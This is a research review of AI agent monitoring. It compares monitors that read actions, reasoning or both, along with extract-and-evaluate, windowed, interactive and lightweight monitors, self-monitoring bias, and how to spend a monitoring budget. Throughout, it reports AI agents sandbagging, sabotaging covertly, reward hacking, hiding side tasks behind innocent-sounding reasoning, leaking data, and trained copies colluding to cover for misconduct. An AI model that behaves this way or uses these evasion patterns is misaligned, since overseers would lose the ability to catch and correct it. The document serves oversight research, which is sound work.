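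Reading both channels added little to reading the reasoning alone, and it lowered the average score for six of the seven other models. The result for one of those six, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is doubtful because its scores for law and science are both 34.91 percent, which looks like a copying error. A monitor with both texts has more information, but it may flag less because a tidy explanation in the answer persuades it that the cue made no difference. Or it may be better at passing answers that really did not depend on the cue, an improvement that this score cannot measure.

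When Wang and colleagues increased the smaller Ouro model's loops from four to eight, its answer-only average fell from 33.0 to 16.9 percent, while its reasoning-only average fell only from 71.0 to 68.8 percent. Some answers became much shorter. In one preference question, the answer went from 156 tokens to 6, though the reasoning still discussed the user's preference.

Adding loops made the reasoning clearly less informative only when the prompt also told the model to conceal the cue, and then only on some tasks. On logic, the smaller model's reasoning-only score fell from 77.9 percent with four loops to 41.8 percent with eight. Scores on science and engineering also fell, but the other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Looping alone did not seem to make reasoning less informative. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model, averaged 81.4 percent on reasoning alone when not told to conceal the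 cue, compared with 66.1 to 76.9 percent for six ordinary models.

The Ouro models have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues left out agent and coding tasks because the available looped models could not handle them. Their results are good evidence that short answers reveal little about borrowed guesses, but they provide almost no evidence about an agent whose actions fill a long log of commands.

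### Comparisons from developers

OpenAI's researchers built a broader set of tests for *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Some use planted hints, much as Wang and colleagues did. Others use problems with very few routes to a solution and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. In the tests closest to real oversight, the monitor has to judge a property of the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

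OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also reports that, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only actions and outputs. OpenAI has since added results from these tests to the system cards (the safety reports published with models) of several models, starting with o3. It has also published some of the datasets and code.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. One reads the task and the reasoning, another reads the task, the tool calls with their results and the final output, and the third reads all of these. On average across the tests without pressure to evade monitoring, the two monitors that could read reasoning did substantially better than the one that could not.

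Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its actions and outputs were more informative. Only part of that increase was a real improvement. Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hints that had influenced them, but in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher only because it hid them less well.

The card also covers tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave. In one, Astra had to attack a decoy server. When the prompt did not mention monitoring, the reasoning-only monitor and the monitor that read everything both caught every successful attack. In another, Astra had to sabotage services in a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems and conceal the sabotage. The monitors that could read actions did significantly better than the one limited to reasoning, and a monitor that read everything missed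 almost nothing. OpenAI had designed that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms.

Anthropic's results agree with METR's. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed covert side tasks undetected in 11.4 percent of cases when the monitor could not read its reasoning, and in 2.7 percent when it could. In another test, described in *Covert Capabilities* from the same summary, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 4 to 5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 between 0 and 3 percent. When the comparison models reasoned at length, they tended to mention the side task in reasoning the monitor could read. All the models did about equally well when their reasoning was hidden, so the difference seems to come from what they wrote in it.

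In *RSI Control* (2026), a study of covert sabotage, monitors could separate bad runs from harmless ones almost perfectly when they were also shown the agent's reasoning, which was available for two agents.

| Test | Actions or answers only | Reasoning only | Both | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: GPT-5 with side tasks | 52% caught | — | 80% caught | 5% |
| METR: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with side tasks, summarised reasoning | 72% caught | — | 78% caught | 5% |
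| *Section 4b*: Claude Mythos Preview with covert tasks | 11.4% undetected | — | 2.7% undetected | — |
| Wang and colleagues: Ouro-2.6B-Thinking answering questions | score 36% | score 72% | score 75% | not counted |
| Wang and colleagues: seven other models answering questions | score 29–64% | score 66–81% | score 56–76% | not counted |
| OpenAI: Astra attacking a decoy, monitoring not mentioned | — | 100% caught | 100% caught | — |
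| OpenAI: Astra sabotaging services and hiding it | better than reasoning only | weakest | nearly all caught | — |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because the tests differ in what they count as bad and how many false alarms they allow. The figures for Mythos Preview also can't be converted into catch rates, because an agent that fails at its side task doesn't count as undetected.

### When actions are enough

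Monitoring actions alone is enough when the harmful step is visible in the log and hard to explain as part of the task. OpenAI concludes from its tests that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating even if the monitor saw no reasoning. METR's strongest monitors likewise caught the side tasks that required a lot of activity.

A reasoning-only monitor can be at a disadvantage when the misconduct is acting without permission. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether an agent got the user's consent before a sensitive step. In some runs the user gave approval in a later message, which the reasoning-only monitor could not see. A monitor that reads actions also needs the conversation around them, because a deletion can be disastrous if the user didn't request it.

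Actions are not enough for sandbagging, where failure and misconduct look alike. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both reduced their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A monitor that read only the reasoning, and was looking specifically for sandbagging, caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors, even when the prompt told the model to avoid detection. (Against Astra under the same instructions, it caught fewer than 11 percent.)

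OpenAI also ran the first layer of its general monitoring system on the full record of these runs, and it caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. The two monitors had different instructions as well as different inputs, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of what each one read. Still, if a monitor's instructions don't specify what to look for, it can read everything and miss what a narrower monitor would find.

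"Action-only" monitoring looks so poor in OpenAI's average because that average combines question answering with tool use. The action may be a single letter in a multiple-choice test but hundreds of commands and their results in a coding task. A coding agent's actions should therefore reveal more than the average suggests, at least about harms that leave a trace in the log.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

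Much of the misconduct in these experiments happened because researchers prompted the models to misbehave. OpenAI told Astra to attack the decoy because the model rarely did so by itself. Researchers could instead wait for a model to misbehave unprompted, but it may not. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tried the one public dataset from OpenAI's suite that tests a property of the result, but DiffusionGemma did not misbehave, so there was no misbehavior to score.

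Tests that prompt a model to misbehave probably overstate how much monitors catch by reading reasoning. An agent given a secret second task has a definite plan to discuss, which a monitor can easily recognise. An agent that cuts corners on its own initiative may describe this as ordinary work. When Astra cheated on coding tasks with impossible requirements, it often presented the workaround as a normal way to organise code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. Duzan and Stickland similarly found that detection from reasoning can collapse when a casual aside replaces an explicit instruction. Anthropic is suitably cautious in treating Claude Mythos 5.1's skill at covert side tasks, together with its control over its reasoning, as only "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

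The labels are also a problem. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the consent test by hand, they found that most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader about what the agent had done or which step needed approval. In tests with coding tasks meant to be impossible, the grader may count a solution as a cheat even if the model found an honest way to meet the requirement.

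Small samples make such errors matter more. In one comparison of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol's lower detection rate came from two missed runs. OpenAI leaves out property-test results with fewer than three bad runs, but with exactly three, a single miss still lowers the detection rate by 33 percentage points.

The monitor and the agent often come from the same developer. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both itself and Astra. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's monitors on transcripts from the version of GPT-5 with visible reasoning. A related model may be unusually good at interpreting the agent's phrasing, or it may miss the same bad excuses, so these results could overstate or understate how much monitors catch. Wang and colleagues compared two OpenAI models with their Qwen monitor on the logic task only, and all three agreed on more than 90 percent of cases.

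METR's thresholds are also uncertain. It had about 120 harmless runs from which to set a 5 percent false alarm rate, so roughly six runs determined each threshold. When METR allowed for this, some of its uncertainty ranges widened to about 50 percentage points. The harmless runs were also just the main tasks without the side tasks, so they lacked the mixture of odd requests and half-finished work in real traffic.

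A company that can tolerate one false alarm in 10,000 runs would need tens of thousands of harmless runs to set its threshold. The best channel at a 5 percent false-alarm rate may not be the best at 0.01 percent. Reading reasoning could do worse at such a strict setting, because honest agents also consider bad ideas. Some of the false alarms on GPT-5.6 Sol came from runs where its reasoning mentioned shortcuts that were temporary or that it later undid.

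### What a comparison can still establish

Some of these faults matter less if the aim is to compare channels, not to predict how much a monitor will catch in practice. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the runs labelled bad are really harmless. A monitor with a true detection rate *r* and a false alarm rate *f* will then appear to catch

measured rate = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *f*

If two monitors read the same runs and have the same false alarm rate, the runs wrongly labeled bad add the same amount to both measured catch rates. The measured gap is therefore (1 − *e*) times the true gap, where *e* is the share of bad labels that are wrong, so the gap looks smaller but the same monitor stays ahead. If a fifth of the bad labels are wrong and the false alarm rate is 5 percent, true catch rates of 80 and 52 percent would be measured as 65 and about 43 percent. The gap would fall from 28 points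 to about 22, and the monitor that reads the reasoning would still have the higher rate.

The argument holds only if the mistakes affect both monitors equally and both have the same false alarm rate. METR set the rates to be equal, but Wang and colleagues did not measure them. Prompted misconduct is a more serious problem because prompting can make a model's reasoning more revealing without changing its actions much. This gives the monitor that reads reasoning an advantage, even when both monitors are compared on the same runs.

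METR's results are therefore fairly good evidence that reading reasoning as well as actions helps, but weak evidence that it adds 28 points for a coding agent nobody has told to misbehave. This objection applies less to OpenAI's sabotage result. If prompting favours monitors that read reasoning, it should have helped the reasoning-only monitor, yet the monitors that could read actions still did better. However, Astra was also told to hide what it was doing in that test, so its reasoning may have lacked evidence that an unprompted saboteur would leave there.

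## Do longer traces and stronger monitors help?

METR's monitors caught more when they could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But Wang and colleagues found that, for most of their small models, a monitor scored lower with the reasoning and the answer together than with the reasoning alone. More text gives a monitor more evidence, but also more excuses that can mislead it.

### Catching more by reading less

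Arike, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *How Does Information Access Affect LLM Monitors' Ability to Detect Sabotage?* As in METR's tests, every agent had an ordinary main task and some also had a side task. The tasks came from three collections. In SHADE-Arena, agents work as personal assistants over many steps. In MLE-Sabotage, they do machine-learning engineering. BigCodeBench-Sabotage consists of single-step programming problems. The monitors differed in what they could read:

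| Monitor | What it read before giving a score |
|---|---|
| Action-only | Tool calls |
| Reasoning-only | Everything else the agent wrote |
| Reasoning and actions | The whole record |
| Extract-and-evaluate | Excerpts that a first monitor had picked from the whole record |

"Everything else" includes messages to the user, which Taylor and colleagues would have grouped with the actions.

Reading the whole record worked best in only one of eight combinations of monitor model and task collection, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitored SHADE-Arena. Extract-and-evaluate came first in the other seven, though not always by a clear margin. Arike and colleagues call this the "less-is-more effect". Action-only monitoring came last in five of the eight combinations and never came first, so the effect is not an argument for hiding the reasoning from the monitor.

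The researchers read transcripts to find out why. Agents were often open about their side task, and some quoted it in their reasoning. Monitors tended to take this openness as a sign that the user had asked for the work, even though they could also read the user's actual request. In the date function example, the agent might mention "the special case that the task requires" in its trace, and a monitor might accept this without checking the user's request, which included no such case.

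Some of this may be an artefact of the tests. An agent assigned a side task can quote real instructions, so its reasoning sounds as if it is following orders. It would have no such instructions if it cut corners on its own initiative, though it could still make the shortcut sound innocent, as GPT-6 Astra did.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents that write more are easier to monitor by comparing models that reason at length with versions of the same models that do not. On the subtler side tasks, a reasoning-only monitor caught 61.7 percent of bad runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode off. With it on, the transcripts were about ten times longer, but the monitor caught only 20.0 percent. Suspicious remarks were easier to find in short transcripts, and the monitor also gave unusually low scores to short harmless transcripts, which made the bad ones stand out.

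The ranking reversed when each agent had the monitoring method that suited it best, with monitoring working better on the reasoning model than on its counterpart in all four comparisons. So the long traces contained more useful evidence, but a monitor that just read them from start to finish could not use it.

These transcripts were between 1,000 and 40,000 tokens long, which is short for an agent that works all day. Filtering helped GPT-4.1-mini more than the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every setting, so stronger monitors may need it less. But transcripts are also getting longer, and *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) found that monitors become less accurate as more harmless text surrounds a dangerous action.

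### Extract, then evaluate

Extract-and-evaluate splits the monitor's work between two models, or between two calls to the same model:

1. The extractor reads the agent's task and the whole record, and reasons about what looks suspicious.
2. It gives no score. Instead, it picks out the excerpts from the reasoning or actions that best support the suspicion.
3. The evaluator receives a description of the task and these excerpts, and nothing else.
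4. The evaluator returns the suspicion score.

The evaluator sees a request to repair a function next to a line that handles a single date, so the mismatch is easy to notice. It has not read pages of reasoning that gradually make the odd step seem normal. Arike and colleagues found that this approach often worked even when the excerpts included some of the agent's justifications.

With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the method caught 16.8 percentage points more bad runs than the next-best approach on the programming problems and 19.9 points more on the subtler side tasks. With the larger GPT-4.1 as evaluator, the overall gain rose to 31.5 points, but part of that gain comes from using a better model, since the other methods used only GPT-4.1-mini.

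The evaluator adds little compute because it reads only the task description and the excerpts. The extractor reads the whole record, but an ordinary monitor would have to do that too. If the record has 40,000 tokens and the task description and excerpts total 1,000, the evaluator adds 2.5 percent to the text the monitors read.

A weakness of the method is that the evaluator cannot recover anything the extractor leaves out. In SHADE-Arena, the extractor fairly often judged the side task harmless or invented a justification for it, and so left out the most incriminating passages. Arike and colleagues said they were not yet ready to recommend the method for practical use.

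### Reading a long trace in windows

A monitor can also read the whole trace in pieces. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor based on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. It reads the agent's task and reasoning but not its tool results or final answer. The user describes in the prompt what to look for, either specifically (did the agent leak this email address?) or broadly (did it violate anyone's privacy?).

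OwlSight reads inputs of up to 32,768 tokens in one go. It divides a longer trace into windows of roughly that size and repeats the task and the description in each. Neighbouring windows share 6,144 tokens, so a short passage at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. OwlSight scores every window and averages the two highest scores. If five windows score 0.05, 0.10, 0.92, 0.70 and 0.08, the trace scores 0.81. Averaging all five would dilute the two high scores and give 0.37.

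Using two windows instead of one gives some protection against false alarms, although one very high score can still pull the average over the threshold. Suppose that each window of a harmless trace has a 5 percent chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. In a trace of eight windows, or about 200,000 tokens, there would be a 34 percent chance that at least one window scores above the threshold, but only about a 6 percent chance that two or more do. OwlSight applies the same threshold to long and short traces, so an operator would need to check whether long ones raise more false alarms.

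Windows also separate pieces of evidence that make sense only together. If an agent forms a plan at the start of a trace and carries it out 100,000 tokens later, no window contains both. Ben-Levi and colleagues' software for linking related steps, described below, addresses a similar problem in records of actions.

Yan and colleagues show that training on windows reduces peak memory use by 25.5 to 49.2 percent compared with training on whole traces, but this comparison does not measure detection. Only four of the 11 categories in their main tests contained traces long enough to need windows, so the test scores mostly reflect how well a small specialised monitor performs and are weak evidence of how well the windows work.

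The scores are g-mean² multiplied by 100, so random guessing gives at most 25. The table compares OwlSight with the best of four general models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4-flash, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8-Flash) and the best of four guard models, which developers train to recognise unsafe content. The best model may differ from row to row.

| Category and type of description | OwlSight | Best general model | Best guard model |
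|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 categories, specific | 70 | 68 | 49 |
| Average of 11 categories, broad | 67 | 55 | 41 |
| Sycophancy, specific | 78 | 76 | 58 |
| Sycophancy, broad | 79 | 61 | 42 |
| Privacy, specific | 75 | 72 | 62 |
| Privacy, broad | 64 | 33 | 10 |
| Sabotage, specific | 86 | 95 | 81 |
| Sabotage, broad | 66 | 98 | 81 |
| Deception, specific | 49 | 65 | 59 |
| Deception, broad | 46 | 65 | 52 |
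| Reward hacking, specific | 18 | 41 | 44 |
| Reward hacking, broad | 41 | 58 | 24 |

OwlSight has the best averages but is behind on sabotage, deception and reward hacking, the categories that matter most to someone overseeing an agent. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is checked, as the coding agent does with its special case for one date. When given a specific description of the reward hack, OwlSight does worse than random guessing.

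The comparison also favours OwlSight. Yan and colleagues chose its threshold using validation data, while the general models had to answer with a single label and had no threshold to adjust. The team also cut the guard models' inputs to 16,000 characters, and one guard model never received the description of what to look for. OwlSight's lead on specific descriptions is only 1.3 points before rounding and could easily disappear in a fairer test. Its lead on broad descriptions is larger, though a general model with a few worked examples in its prompt might narrow it.

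A larger base model did not reliably fix the weak categories. In a nine-billion-parameter version of OwlSight, the score rose from 18 to 36 on specific reward-hacking descriptions but fell from 41 to 19 on broad ones. A three-billion-parameter version, built on Llama, had lower averages than either but did much better on sabotage (95 for both types of description) and deception (63 and 60). The tests for sabotage and deception used only 137 and 173 traces, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, an operator should not choose a monitor by its average score.

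### Missing the evidence or excusing it

A monitor may pass a bad run because it missed or misread the important step, or because it read the step correctly but rated it acceptable. Anwar and colleagues' analysis showed that these failures need different remedies, so it helps to know which is more common.

*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used six cheap models to monitor Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger agent, on bad runs that other researchers had made especially hard to detect. The records contained no reasoning, so the monitors had to judge the actions alone, using a version of extract-and-evaluate. Claude Opus 5 then classified 200 missed runs for each monitor.

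| What went wrong | Missed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor did not notice the harmful action | 621 | 52% |
| It noticed only part of the harmful behaviour | 34 | 3% |
| It described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 23% |
| It recognised the harm but gave too low a score | 272 | 23% |

In nearly half of the misses, the monitor had found the evidence but failed to act on it, so giving the monitor more of the record would not help in those cases.

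Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to help the monitors with notes from ordinary software. One program linked each step to earlier ones, for instance when the agent ran a file it had created many steps before. Security scanners marked commands that deserved attention. A separate model read only the user's task and listed what it allowed, and a program compared this list with what the agent had done. A mismatch is a concrete reason to doubt the agent's account of its own work.

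With the notes, five of the six monitors caught a larger share of bad runs at a 5 percent false alarm rate, by up to 19 percentage points. The notes corrected 21 to 32 percent of each type of failure. Afterwards, the monitors rarely overlooked the harmful action altogether, and in most of the remaining misses they excused it or scored it too low. Software can point a weak monitor to the evidence but is less effective at making it draw the right conclusion.

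The same study shows where a stronger model is most useful. On a smaller set of 400 runs, with the notes included, the researchers upgraded the extractor, the evaluator or both:

| Extractor | Evaluator | AUROC | Bad runs caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.79 | 46% |
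| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.81 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.81 | 43% |

AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Upgrading only the evaluator closed 84 percent of the AUROC gap with Qwen3.6-Flash and 91 percent with GPT-5.4-mini. Upgrading only the extractor closed 21 percent of the gap with Qwen3.6-Flash and none with GPT-5.4-mini. The evaluator is also the more convenient one to upgrade because it reads far less text.

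### Telling the monitor what to check

Sometimes even a capable monitor fails because nobody has told it what to compare. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested this with a deliberately narrow task, in which an assistant tells a customer a piece of personal information and the monitor has to decide whether it belongs to another customer. Xu measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean replies approved, and gives it a ceiling:

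balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × *TV*

*TV*, the total variation distance, measures how different clean and leaking records look, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the leaked address could just as well have been the customer's own, *TV* is 0 and no monitor, however capable, can score above 50 percent. If the leak is obvious, as when the assistant gives a blood type as a delivery address, *TV* is 1 and a monitor can get a perfect score.

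Nine models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 60.9 percent on the obvious leaks. A program of about 20 lines got every case right by looking the value up in a list of plausible ones. Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better, though with nine models only a large effect would have been visible. When the prompt told the models to check whether the value was the right kind, their average rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent.

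For leaks that nobody could recognise from the reply alone, the models needed both the missing information and a rule for using it. Six models given the customer's true record, but no instruction to compare, averaged 68.2 percent. When they were also told to compare, all six scored 100 percent. Models asked to imagine what the assistant would have said without the other customer's data performed at chance.

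These models were fairly old and a simple check works on this task, so the result doesn't show that capability is unimportant for monitoring in general. But it is a good reason to improve a monitor's instructions before switching to a larger model. OpenAI's sandbagging test suggests the same.

### How far behind can a monitor be?

The capability gap between monitor and agent matters most when the monitor has to work out what an action does without help, as in METR's tests with the reasoning hidden. Monitoring is easier when the agent states its plan openly in its reasoning. A weak monitor can understand "I'll return the expected answer for this date" even if it could not have spotted the trick in a long file, but it may be unable to check a technical excuse in the same trace.

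Some researchers have tried to quantify how much stronger an agent can safely be than its monitor. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, cites an analysis of chains of AI overseers in which oversight succeeded less than 52 percent of the time once the overseen system was 400 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a chess rating scale on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten game points for every one the opponent scores.) But real monitoring is more than a single contest, since the monitor may have access to the agent's reasoning, software to help it, and a human reviewer for doubtful cases. Each of these changes how large a gap in strength the monitor can tolerate.

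Ben-Levi and colleagues' results also suggest that no single number describes how well monitors detect bad runs. On the same runs by the same strong agent, GPT-4.1-mini caught 18 percent and Qwen3.6-Flash caught 51 percent, though both are cheap models that an operator might use for routine monitoring. Even with the notes and a 5 percent false alarm rate, Qwen3.6-Flash missed about half of the bad runs. They conclude that such monitors are suitable for early detection but not good enough to make final decisions about very subtle attacks.

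A weak monitor may do better if it can talk to the agent. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) let monitors question agents as they worked, for instance about why an email was going to an outside address. The monitors could not block anything, and the agents could ignore them. In SHADE-Arena, agents completed a harmful side task in 46.0 percent of runs when they expected live questions but received none, and in 20.7 percent when Claude Opus 4.7 questioned them.

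Completion also fell with the weaker monitors, including some that scored below the agent on a general capability index. Generic questions did not have the same effect, so the monitor still had to notice something specific, but it did not have to reach a correct verdict or recognize when the agent's reply was misleading. Shan and colleagues found that the monitor's questions helped later reviewers judge a run, but the agent's answers gave no consistent extra help.

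The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 9 to 43 percentage points. Questions came only after an action was complete, too late to prevent the first harmful email. Frequent questioning also seemed to make agents somewhat worse at honest work. Questioning agents is a promising way to use a weak monitor while they are still working, but it cannot help an operator who reviews the records the next day.

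### Does the monitor need time to think?

A monitor that reasons before giving a score is slower and costs more, and the extra reasoning does not always improve its verdict. In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, Ferrao and Kumar (2026) trained monitors called Gleipnir that read a record once and return a probability without writing anything. The monitors learned from 7,836 records judged by a much larger model, Kimi K3. They read messages, tool calls and results, but not the agent's private reasoning.

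On six benchmarks not used in training, the 27-billion-parameter Gleipnir averaged 0.951 and Claude Opus 4.6, which reasoned before answering, averaged 0.942. The score is a version of AUROC that counts only false alarm rates up to 20 percent, where 1 is perfect. The difference is within the margin of error, but Gleipnir cost 229 times less to run.

That comparison is between a specialist and a general model, so it cannot isolate the value of thinking. A closer comparison is between the four-billion-parameter Gleipnir, which gives a score without a rationale, and a monitor that other researchers trained to write a rationale first. Both were built from the same base model and the same collection of records. Gleipnir scored 0.086 higher. The two monitors learned from different teachers by different methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rationale either, but it is evidence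 against the assumption that a monitor must write a rationale to judge well.

The form of the answer can matter too. Ferrao and Kumar asked an untrained Qwen3.5-9B for a harmful-or-harmless decision and used its probability as the score. This gave 0.698, compared with 0.486 when they asked for a rating from 0 to 10. They suspect that a rating mixes up how sure the model is with how bad the behaviour would be. That might also explain some cases in Ben-Levi and colleagues' study where monitors recognised harm but scored it too low.

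Small monitors lost their advantage on harder cases. On 40 attacks that people designed to exploit monitors' blind spots, the larger Gleipnir scored 0.299 and GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.734. Terra, which gave its decision without a written rationale, caught 55 percent of the attacks at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Two versions of Claude Opus, running inside a full coding-agent program, caught 60 to 62 percent. On these attacks, the strength of the model seems to have mattered more than the opportunity to reason.

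Like OwlSight, Gleipnir was weak at detecting reward hacking. In a set of coding runs, the larger version flagged 28 percent of 124 reward hacks and 1.1 percent of 1,823 legitimate runs. Its teacher, Kimi K3, flagged 53 percent of the hacks but also 6.0 percent of the legitimate runs. The smaller Gleipnir flagged only 2 percent of the hacks.

More than half of the hacks came from one problem, where agents had written a correct general solution and then added the sample answer from the tests. Gleipnir flagged 3 percent of these and 60 percent of the other hacks. Ferrao and Kumar point out that the label on this problem depends on what the agent intended, which is hard to tell from its actions. A monitor that could read the reasoning might have done better on these runs, but looking longer at the same actions probably would not have helped.

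Spare compute may be better used for several independent judgements than for one long one. Ben-Levi and colleagues ran each evaluator five times on the same excerpts and averaged the scores. The share of bad runs caught at a 5 percent false alarm rate rose from 51 to 60 percent for Qwen3.6-Flash, from 43 to 49 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 18 to 22 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Averaging reduces the randomness in a judgement but does not remove errors that the model makes every time, which may be why the weakest evaluator gained least.

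### Monitoring an agent with a copy of itself

An operator can completely close the capability gap between agent and monitor by using a second copy of the agent as the monitor. But Anwar and colleagues' analysis implies that a copy that predicts the agent perfectly may also share its standards for acceptable behavior.

The copy's opinion depends on how the operator asks for it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for correctness or risk. In some cases, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In others, the model had just taken the action itself and rated it in the same response or in answer to a follow-up question.

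In a coding test, models distinguished working code from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation. This fell to 0.92 with a follow-up question and 0.89 within the same response, mainly because models rated their own failing code more generously. In another test, this leniency made a monitor five times more likely to approve code that the agent had written under the influence of a malicious comment in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own.

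Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the position of the action in the conversation, and was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Khullar and colleagues also varied how long one model could reason before rating, but longer reasoning did not consistently improve its ratings.

An operator can easily fix this by pasting the record into a new conversation and asking there. Some may be tempted to continue the agent's own conversation instead, partly because a follow-up question can reuse computation from the agent's run, which saves money. They may also fail to notice the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's code, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the biased formats, so a test on ready-made examples would have suggested that those formats were safe. The experiments used short, fairly simple tasks, and the bias could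 be larger or smaller in a run of several hundred steps.

However, the copy keeps the same standards in a new conversation. It might also recognise misconduct and cover for it. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to do this. They found that retraining on one discovered kind of collusion reduced the undiscovered kinds from 91 percent of cases to between 14 and 20 percent with three of four methods.

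A second monitor from another developer is useful whether or not anyone suspects such collusion, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent, even if it is the weaker model. A copy of the agent is more useful for explaining difficult reasoning, while the outside model is better at judging whether the explanation is an excuse.

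## How should a fixed monitoring budget be divided?

A stronger evaluator, a second monitor from another developer and repeated readings of the same excerpts can all improve a verdict, but each takes tokens, time or attention that an operator could have used on other runs. An operator who cannot use all of them on every run has to decide how to prevent as much harm as possible within fixed limits on tokens, delay and human review.

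### What one more reading is worth

Suppose an operator can afford to have a monitor read one more record. On average, the harm this prevents is the product of four quantities:

harm prevented = chance that the run is harmful × harm it would do × chance that the monitor catches it × share of the harm that someone can still prevent

Because the quantities multiply, reading prevents no harm if any of them is zero. Even a perfect monitor prevents nothing if the harm is already complete and irreversible. It makes sense to rank what to read by harm prevented per token, so reading a 40,000-token reasoning trace has to prevent four times as much harm as reading a 10,000-token action log to deserve the same priority.

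Operators can rarely estimate all four quantities. Researchers usually simplify the problem by treating all harmful runs as equally bad and fixing the share of harmless runs that a monitor may flag. For example, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) looks for the monitor and threshold that catch the largest share of harmful runs while flagging fewer than 10 percent of harmless ones.

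### Starting with the most suspicious runs

The Neyman–Pearson rule, a basic result in statistics, solves this simpler problem. It uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how often harmful and harmless runs produce a given record *x*, such as a log of actions:

*Λ*(*x*) = *P*(*x* | harmful) ÷ *P*(*x* | harmless)

If a line of code that returns a fixed answer for a single date appears in one in ten harmful runs but only one in 500 harmless runs, its ratio is 50, meaning it is 50 times as common in harmful runs. The rule is to flag every run whose ratio is above a cut-off, set as low as the limit on false alarms allows. Any other rule with the same number of false alarms would have to replace some of the flagged runs with runs that have lower ratios, so it could not catch more harmful runs.

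The guarantee holds only if the operator knows the true ratios. A monitor's score is an estimate, and a monitor that lowers its score because of an agent's excuses will rank some runs wrongly. The ratio also doesn't account for how common harmful runs are. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a ratio of 50 raises the chance that a particular run is harmful from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. That may justify reading the run's reasoning, but not shutting down the agent.

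### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, an operator has 10,000 agent runs a day, 10 of which are harmful. Each run produces 40,000 tokens of reasoning and 10,000 tokens of actions and answers. Reading everything would take 500 million tokens, but the budget is 150 million.

One option is to pick 30 percent of the runs at random and read them in full, which uses the whole budget. On average, the sample contains three harmful runs, and a monitor that catches 90 percent of the harmful runs it reads will find 2.7 of them.

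The other option is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one:

1. A screening monitor reads the actions and answers of all 10,000 runs, which takes 100 million tokens.
2. It flags 12 percent of the runs, or 1,200, including eight of the ten harmful ones.
3. A reasoning monitor reads the traces of the flagged runs, which takes 48 million tokens.
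4. It catches 90 percent of the eight harmful runs, or 7.2.

The cascade catches more than two and a half times as many harmful runs as random full reading, for slightly fewer tokens. It also saves reviewers' time. If the reasoning monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless runs it reads, people have to review about 31 cases a day, which takes roughly five hours at ten minutes each. With the same false alarm rate, random full reading would give them about 63 cases, fewer than three of them actually harmful.

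The likelihood ratios explain the difference. A flag from the screen is about 6.7 times as common among harmful runs as among harmless ones, and a flag from the reasoning monitor is 45 times as common. Together, the two flags multiply the odds that a run is harmful by about 300, from 1:999 to about 300:999, so 23 percent of the cases that reach a person are harmful.

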